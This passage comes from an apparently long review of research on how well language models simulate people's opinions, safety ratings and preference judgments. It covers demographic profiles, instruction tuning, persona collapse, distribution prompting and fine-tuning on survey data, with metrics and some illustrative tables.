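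Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that groups which differ in reality give similar answers when simulated, but a low correlation doesn't show this by itself. The correlation could also be low if the simulated groups were all far apart but the wrong groups were furthest apart. That could easily happen if a model exaggerates differences between ideologies, as it does when a profile states an ideology. Some of these profiles did include political orientation.

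The selection of pairs also lowers the correlation. If every chosen pair of groups differs by between 0.40 and 0.45, a model could correctly make all of them very different and still get their order wrong. And when researchers search many small groups for the largest differences, some of the winners will owe their place to a few unusual respondents. These problems would push the correlations towards zero, though, and don't readily explain why several are clearly negative. (The two identical Llama figures for political opinions, −0.2646 in both versions, may be a copying error.)

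Adding detail didn't help in the study's other tests. When the researchers expanded profiles by 1,200 to 1,500 tokens without changing the underlying characteristics, agreement with human moral choices hardly changed. The best profile went from 0.82 to 0.78, and the worst stayed at 0.43. The added narrative was invented, so the result doesn't rule out that a person's actual life story would add something. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) also reports that additional attributes can reduce agreement with people.

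For opinions, profiles that included education and gender were relatively reliable, while combining political identity with income often made the simulation worse. The best combinations differed between models and tasks, so one that worked in this study may not work for others.

### Instruction tuning and divided opinion

Models may prefer their default answer partly because of instruction tuning, the training that turns a program that continues text into an assistant. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, compared 13 models before and after this training, using questions from 20 datasets. The models had to predict how a whole population's answers were distributed. The score is

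S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)],

where P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U an even split between the options. TVD is the total variation distance used earlier for segments of a simulated population. If people split 80 to 20 and the model predicts 70 to 30, the distances are 0.1 and 0.3 and the score is 67. An even split scores 0. (For stability, the benchmark replaces the denominator with its average over the dataset.)

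Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The benefit shrank as human answers became more divided (correlation −0.94) and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a two-option question. On more divided questions, the tuned models predicted people's answers worse than the untuned ones did.

A further analysis found that instruction tuning raised the average score by 6.5 points through better instruction following and lowered it by 1.7 points through more concentrated predictions. Instruction tuning therefore helps overall but hurts on the questions where simulated disagreement matters most. The researchers read the untuned models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to write down percentages. This difference probably doesn't explain the decline, because they had checked that written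 percentages gave the tuned models their best results.

The group comparison by Bhattacharyya and colleagues is consistent with this. Qwen-72B's correlation on political opinions fell from 0.14 before instruction tuning to −0.12 after it, and none of their models improved.

SimBench also tested groups that share one characteristic. Models' scores were 9.9 points lower for groups defined by how religious they are than for the whole population on the same questions. The drop was 5.0 points for political groups, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so these drops are probably larger than usual. The drops also don't measure the effect of adding a profile, because a small group can be harder to predict than a population under any prompt. To know whether naming the group helped, one would have to compare the model's general prediction with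 the group's answers.

Hu and colleagues found that the best models predicted ordinary opinion surveys relatively well. The models did worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. On conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes and ratings of jokes, their predictions were often less accurate than assuming an even split of answers. A model's safety training could explain a dislike of manipulation, but humour is clearly a matter of taste, so the difficulty with inferred answers extends beyond contested values.

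### Finding the cause of a missing effect

A regression on human answers and one extra question to the model can separate the three causes. Suppose people choose between an answer for rent control and one against it, and a model's default verdict matches 60% of their choices. A researcher fits a regression that predicts each choice from the person's profile and tests it on people whose data wasn't used to fit it. The researcher also asks the model which answer the person would prefer and, in a separate question, whether the person supports rent control. Each of the invented results below would indicate a different cause.

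| Cause | Regression predicts the choice | Model guesses the position | Model's verdict matches the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profile is uninformative | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| The model fails to use the profile | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| The default overrides the profile | 75% | 74% | 61% |

In the last row, the model can name the person's position but doesn't apply it when comparing the two answers. The cause could be a political default or style, since the answer on the person's side may be longer or clumsier. The judges tested by Ghate and colleagues often chose by style even when the profile stated the person's values. Repeating the test with answers matched for style would help distinguish the two causes.

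The remedy differs in each case. An uninformative profile needs more relevant facts, and Hu and Collier recommend collecting attitudes, beliefs and behaviour as well as demographics. A model that can't draw the inference may need examples or training. If the model's default overrides a correct guess, adding facts to the profile is unlikely to help much.

Real results will often be mixtures. The regression also has to include the right characteristics in the right form, or an informative profile will seem uninformative.

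### Who finds a conversation unsafe

Safety ratings are a borderline case. Different groups of people disagree about what is harmful, but a model trained to follow a company's safety policy may rate harm as if there were one right answer.

The best human data come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In its more detailed part, 123 Americans rated 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad reply. Each person answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made that person's rating "unsafe". Removing 19 careless raters left 104 ratings of each conversation. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and the rest "unsure".

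Safety experts also labelled the conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". A model that learned the experts' policy would therefore be stricter than most people by default.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used these ratings in *GRASP* to test whether demographic groups have distinct views. They divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. They measured agreement with a statistic related to kappa that works for many raters. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic labels among the raters and recalculated it.

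Age and gender made no significant difference on their own, but race did for one group, and combining race with gender revealed more.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

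Only the ratio for White men, a group of just nine raters, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Agreement is low throughout the table, even among people of the same race and gender. Asian women agreed more with other raters than with one another. A profile that gives only race and gender would therefore be a poor guide to how an individual rater would vote, and a model that changed its verdicts little when given such a profile might be right.

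White men differed mostly in choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", while raters overall chose it about twice as often. As with strict and lenient relevance grades, such a difference affects labels on single conversations but may not change which of two answers a person finds safer.

Some of the disagreement comes from how raters carried out the task rather than from their values. The DICES raters were asked to judge the chatbot's reply, so a polite refusal of a horrible request should count as safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits a separate model to each rater's labels and uses these models to find mistakes in carrying out the task and places where the instructions were unclear. If a rater marks a refusal as unsafe because the user's request was horrible, a faithful simulation of their ratings would repeat that misunderstanding,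 but a developer who wants to know what different people consider harmful would prefer to remove it.

There is some direct evidence that demographic profiles help with safety ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which used generated images rated by people from many backgrounds, reports that a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters matched the ratings of demographic groups better when the prompt included the demographic information. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, rose from 0.024 to 0.23. Ignoring ties, this means that the model and the people put two images in the same order about 62% of the time, up from 51%.

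That is a large relative improvement, but the result without demographics is surprisingly poor. Different groups presumably agree that some images are worse than others, and a competent judge should detect those differences without knowing who is viewing the images. As with Llama-2-70B on toxicity, the additional text may have helped the model do the task at all. A comparison with scrambled demographics would show how much of the gain depends on giving the model the right group.

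The wording of the prompt also matters. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) has GPT-4o, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B rate a request "under the given demographic context", for example that of a young, college-educated Asian woman in a city. The model could read this as asking what she would consider unsafe or what would be unsafe for her. On the second reading, a request for advice on walking home alone at night might get a higher risk score even if she would consider the request harmless. A researcher who wants her opinion should ask for the rating she would give.

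DICES would allow a more informative test because every rater judged all 350 conversations. Researchers could give a model 175 of one rater's verdicts and have it predict the other 175, then have it predict the same 175 from only that rater's age, race and gender. If the verdicts improved its predictions and the demographic facts didn't, that would show the model can simulate the rater but needs a profile with some information about how they judge safety.

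## Methods for recovering disagreement that a profile leaves out

A method can make simulated verdicts more varied without better predicting each person's verdict. Assigning answers at random, for instance, can match a population's split but predict individuals worse than a simulation in which everyone agrees. A method recovers the real disagreement only if the simulated users who dissent represent the people who dissent.

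### A person's own verdicts and reasons

The most direct method is to show the model how the person judged other answers. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He and colleagues had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. On each task, an annotator made 100 judgments, choosing A, B or neutral, then watched a replay of the session and explained the decisions aloud. The model received one to eight of these judgments as examples, with or without the reasons, and predicted the annotator's judgments on 60 other pairs.

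The best of the 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their reasons. Compared with the model's default judgment, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. A setup chosen in advance would probably gain less, since the average gains across all 64 were 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. Reasons helped on both tasks, but adding a log of the annotator's clicks and reading time made predictions worse than using verdicts alone.

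Part of the gain comes from information about the particular person. As a control, serving the same purpose as a scrambled profile, the researchers used another annotator's examples, and accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness.

The method helped much less with the verdicts that a consensus judge misses. Annotators disagreed with the majority on 20% of the harmlessness pairs and 23% of the helpfulness pairs. On those pairs, the model matched the annotator's verdict 37% and 36% of the time, respectively. He and colleagues point out that a judge that always predicts the majority verdict would score zero. However, guessing at random among the three options would score 33%. That comparison understates the model's performance, because a judge that usually predicts the majority verdict should score below 33% on these pairs by chance.

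Annotators who often dissented were harder to predict on both tasks. On helpfulness, annotators who often chose neutral were also harder to predict (the correlation between how often they chose it and accuracy was −0.89). Overall, the method did not significantly beat always predicting a person's most frequent verdict. The choice of examples may partly explain this, because the researchers showed the model equal numbers of neutral and decided verdicts where possible, so the prompt couldn't show that someone chose neutral most of the time.

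The annotators didn't judge the same pairs twice, so it isn't clear how much better any model could do. Still, this is evidence that a person's own judgments can improve predictions about helpfulness, something a demographic profile seldom does.

### More description

If nobody has recorded a person's verdicts, researchers can write a longer profile. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, described the same 20 invented people at four lengths, from one sentence giving an occupation to a life story of about 150 words. Seven models played each person and answered 100 open questions on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Another model extracted the opinions from the answers, and Yao measured how much those opinions differed in meaning.

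On most models, the occupation alone produced most of the increase in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location narrowed the range of opinions on three of the seven models. Adding education, income, religion and politics then made almost no difference, but adding a life story widened the range again on all seven. In a small blinded comparison, people judged the answers written with only an occupation to be broader 38% of the time, and those written with the basic demographic facts 29% of the time, but the difference wasn't significant.

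Yao's measure can't show whether the added opinions are the right ones, because it doesn't use real people's views. It can also rise without any disagreement. For example, a simulated beekeeper might answer a question about inheritance tax by discussing family farms, while a simulated nurse discusses care for the elderly. Their opinions are far apart in meaning, but both may support the tax.

A backstory can reduce the variety of a model's answers when the model has to choose from fixed options. In Özkan's experiments with Turkish survey data, the standard deviation of simulated answers without a backstory was 0.40 to 0.56 times that of real people's answers. Adding a backstory lowered that ratio to between 0.20 and 0.37 and made the simulated distribution less accurate. Özkan attributes this to the model role-playing.

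Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. It adds randomness to each answer, but the missing variation is between people. Temperature had a negligible effect on variety in Yao's experiment, and Özkan found that the standard deviation stayed at about half the human level for temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3.

### Profiles built from survey answers

A profile is more useful when the added text records the person's answers to other questions. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built profiles of 500 people in a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. The profiles used answers given before 2023, and models had to predict each person's later answers. The table gives GPT-5.4's results on the panel's regular questionnaires, which cover subjects such as health, politics and personality. The distance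 in the last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the simulated and real answers to a question have the same distribution.

| What the prompt contained | Answers that matched the person's | Distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
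| The same, plus the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

The distance between the distributions fell by 42%, but the share of correct answers rose by only 5.3 points. Some of the drop in distance may therefore have come only from more varied answers. Without personal information, the model received the same prompt 500 times and could easily repeat the same answer, so even scrambled profiles might have made its answers more varied. The rise in correct answers is better evidence that the profiles helped the model tell people apart.

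The profiles didn't recover which people resemble one another. Jia and colleagues grouped respondents by their real answers and then by their simulated ones, and in nearly all settings the two groupings matched about as often as expected by chance. Like the annotators who dissented, people with unusual patterns of answers were the hardest to simulate.

The results by subject count against the claim that simulations reproduce only surface preferences. Simulated distributions were closest to real ones on subjects such as politics and values, religion, and family, and less close on leisure and personality. But people disagreed more on some questions than others, and models did best where people mostly agreed, so these results don't show that politics is easier to simulate in general.

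Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, compared profiles that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from film reviews, shopping histories or survey answers. The model then used 30 profiles at a time to predict how a demographic group would answer a survey. The baseline was a prompt with a single fact about the group, such as "You are Male".

Profiles from other sources rarely beat that one fact. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the total variation distance from the real answers was 0.151 with the single fact, 0.163 with shopping histories and 0.169 with film reviews. One reason is that the model had to guess the shoppers' and reviewers' demographics and put some of them in the wrong group. Predictions improved when the researchers used the known demographics of people from other surveys to assign them to the right groups. For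 one set of profiles, the distance on the General Social Survey fell from 0.184 to 0.159, still slightly worse than with the single fact.

Profiles built from the same survey did better. Those that also used the respondents' true demographics outperformed the single fact once they drew on at least 40% of the survey's questions. With 80%, they outperformed it by 0.008 to 0.020 in all three random splits of the questions.

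A survey often asks about one subject in several ways, so some of these profiles may nearly state the position the model is asked to predict. If a profile records that somebody wants stricter gun permits, the model has little left to infer about their view of a handgun ban. Özkan ran a test that probably leaves more to infer, using five of a respondent's values to predict ten other attitudes. Compared with demographics alone, the values brought predictions closer to the real answers by 2.9 points with Qwen3.6-35B and 3.6 with GLM-5.2, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

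Lee and colleagues measured only group totals, so their gains could come from predicting group proportions better without predicting individuals any better. Neither they nor Jia and colleagues asked anyone to choose between two assistants' answers.

### Asking for the whole distribution at once

Models may favour one answer because of the preference data used to train them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that annotators tend to prefer familiar text, which teaches a model to give the most typical response. To counter this, they ask the model for several possible responses with a probability for each. In a survey simulation, this means asking what share of the population would choose each option rather than what one person would choose.

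Özkan tested this on three models, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and scored the results with

fidelity = 100 × (1 − TVD),

where TVD is the total variation distance between the simulated and real answers. Asking for the distribution raised fidelity by 6.8 to 10.1 points. It also raised the standard deviation from 0.40–0.56 times the human level to 1.26–1.37 times, so the simulated population went from too uniform to too divided.

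This kind of gain doesn't require much knowledge about the population. In this invented example, people answer on a five-point scale, and the last simulation gives every option the same share.

| | Shares of options 1 to 5 | Standard deviation relative to people | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10%, 20%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 1.00 | 100 |
| Collapsed simulation | 0%, 10%, 80%, 10%, 0% | 0.41 | 60 |
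| Even split | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.29 | 80 |

The even split gains 20 points and overshoots the human spread about as much as Özkan's models did. Fidelity scores should therefore be compared with the even split's as well as the collapsed simulation's.

Özkan also tried to correct the overshoot. Sharpening the distribution, which moves probability towards the popular options, brought the spread closer to the human level but shifted the average answer, which lowered fidelity by four points. A correction that kept the average fixed reduced the spread to 1.11 times the human level and raised fidelity by 2.1 points.

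Other evidence also supports asking models for distributions directly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that on nine tasks, distributions that models stated outright tended to be more accurate than those built from repeated individual answers. Models trained on behavioural data were the exception. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it simulated individuals and last when it stated the distribution.

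A model can match the overall share of people who hold each view without correctly predicting who holds it. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models respondents' demographic details and asked for either one answer or a probability for each option. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on American social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. The lookup table predicts the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The last row shows how much more of the variation in answers a demographic attribute explained in the simulation than among real people.

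| | US attitudes: one answer | US attitudes: distribution | World values: one answer | World values: distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from real answers | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Individuals predicted correctly by Claude | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Individuals predicted correctly by the lookup table | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Excess variation explained by demographics (median) | 8.1 points | 10.4 points | 10.7 points | 10.3 points |

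Asking for distributions brought the totals much closer to real ones, but Claude still did no better than the lookup table at predicting individuals. It exaggerated demographic differences about as much as before. In one extreme case, political views explain about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the models' simulated variation.

Özkan proposes asking the model for the distribution once, then assigning each simulated person an answer that suits their profile. This needs only one call to the model, and the share of people giving each answer would be right if the distribution was. But the assignment depends on how well the profile predicts the answer, so it could reproduce the exaggerated link between politics and opinion. Özkan doesn't claim that the method predicts individuals' answers.

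The model may also be remembering published results. When Özkan asked for the result of a past Turkish election, the predicted distribution had a total variation distance of only 0.051 from the official one, but simulating voters individually gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote instead of the actual 42.6%. Özkan attributes the accurate forecast to recall. In another test, an irrelevant change to the prompt moved Qwen's average predicted opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, more than a relevant change did (1.13). No polls exist for two newly written assistant answers, so these forecasts could be less accurate for preference pairs than for national surveys.

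### Training on characters and on survey answers

Training a model to play characters has not prevented collapse. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models complete a 44-question personality test as 1,144 invented people, each with 26 attributes, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 real Americans. Their coverage score is the share of real people whose answers are similar to those of at least one simulated person. The threshold for "similar" varies by real person, depending on how close their answers are to those of the other real people most like them.

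Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version trained on data about literary characters. That version gave the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. Qwen3-32B's coverage also fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after similar training, and a related model that also had reinforcement learning scored 0.38. Xiao and colleagues don't establish the cause. One possible reason is that a model can learn to portray a character convincingly without reproducing how a population's answers vary.

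Models that followed their assigned personality traits most closely also exaggerated them. Xiao and colleagues measured this with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Between personas with high and low levels of a trait, d was above 6 for every model that followed the traits closely, and 13.7 for Qwen3-32B. They note that a d of 2 counts as huge in personality research. These personas had opposite trait levels by design, so a higher standard is appropriate. The models also exceeded the d of about 4.1 that separates the top and bottom thirds of a population when a trait is normally distributed.

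Character training had a different effect on moral judgments. To measure variety, the researchers used

E = 1 / Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the share of simulated people who chose option i. The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen people give the same answer, and E is the number of equally popular options that would produce the same chance. On a five-point scale, E fell from 3.36 to 1.36 on personality after the training of CoSER-Llama-8B, but rose from 2.99 to 4.27 on 131 moral dilemmas. Political ideology explained no more than 0.5% of the variation on the dilemmas in any model. The extra moral variety therefore had almost nothing to do with the personas' politics, though without human answers it isn't clear how much it should have.

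Training on real survey answers gives better results. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers to three social and political surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group. They divided the chance that two simulated members of a group agree by the chance that two real members do, so a ratio above 1 means the simulated answers vary too little.

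Before training, the typical ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models. After roughly 3,000 training examples, it was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Smaller training sets could move the ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started near 1, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before falling back toward 1.

The ratio doesn't show whether the right option is popular. If people split 70 to 30 and the model predicts 30 to 70, the chance of agreement is 0.58 in both cases and the ratio is exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

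|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where C is the chance that two answers agree, p is the human distribution and q the model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly q predicts answers drawn from p. A model that predicts the human distribution well must therefore have nearly the right variety, but a model with the right variety may still predict the distribution badly.

This training could restore some of the within-group disagreement that profiles stating a political party tend to suppress. But it needs thousands of human answers, and the evidence for it covers only groups' survey responses. Refitting attribute weights also requires human data, but it uses judgments of complete answers.

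### Letting the judge report low confidence

If a profile lacks the relevant facts, the model can report that it isn't sure. Dong and colleagues call this lack persona sparsity. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink. The researchers had judges rate their own certainty and set the threshold for high certainty at 80 out of 100.

| GPT-4's judgments | Share with high certainty | Accuracy with high certainty | Accuracy with low certainty |
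|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot answers (PRISM) | 12% | 90% | 70% |
| Opinion survey answers (OpinionQA) | 16% | 80% | 60% |

GPT-4's certainty was therefore informative, but GPT-3.5 reported high certainty on 97% of the survey questions and was no more accurate on them than on the rest.

GPT-4 can also be highly certain when the profile is of little use. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with only the least informative fact from each profile. On the survey questions, the number of high-certainty judgments fell from 480 to 10, as it should if certainty depends on what the model knows about the person. On PRISM, it fell only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4's overall accuracy stayed at 72.7%. GPT-4 was probably confident on those pairs because one answer was clearly better.

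Keeping only confident verdicts can therefore raise accuracy while removing disagreement. On PRISM, the pairs that remain are probably those on which most people would agree anyway. On the opinion survey, confident verdicts seem to identify people whose profiles reveal something about their views, but they cover only 16% of the data. For the other 84%, researchers would need to collect more relevant facts or ask the people themselves.
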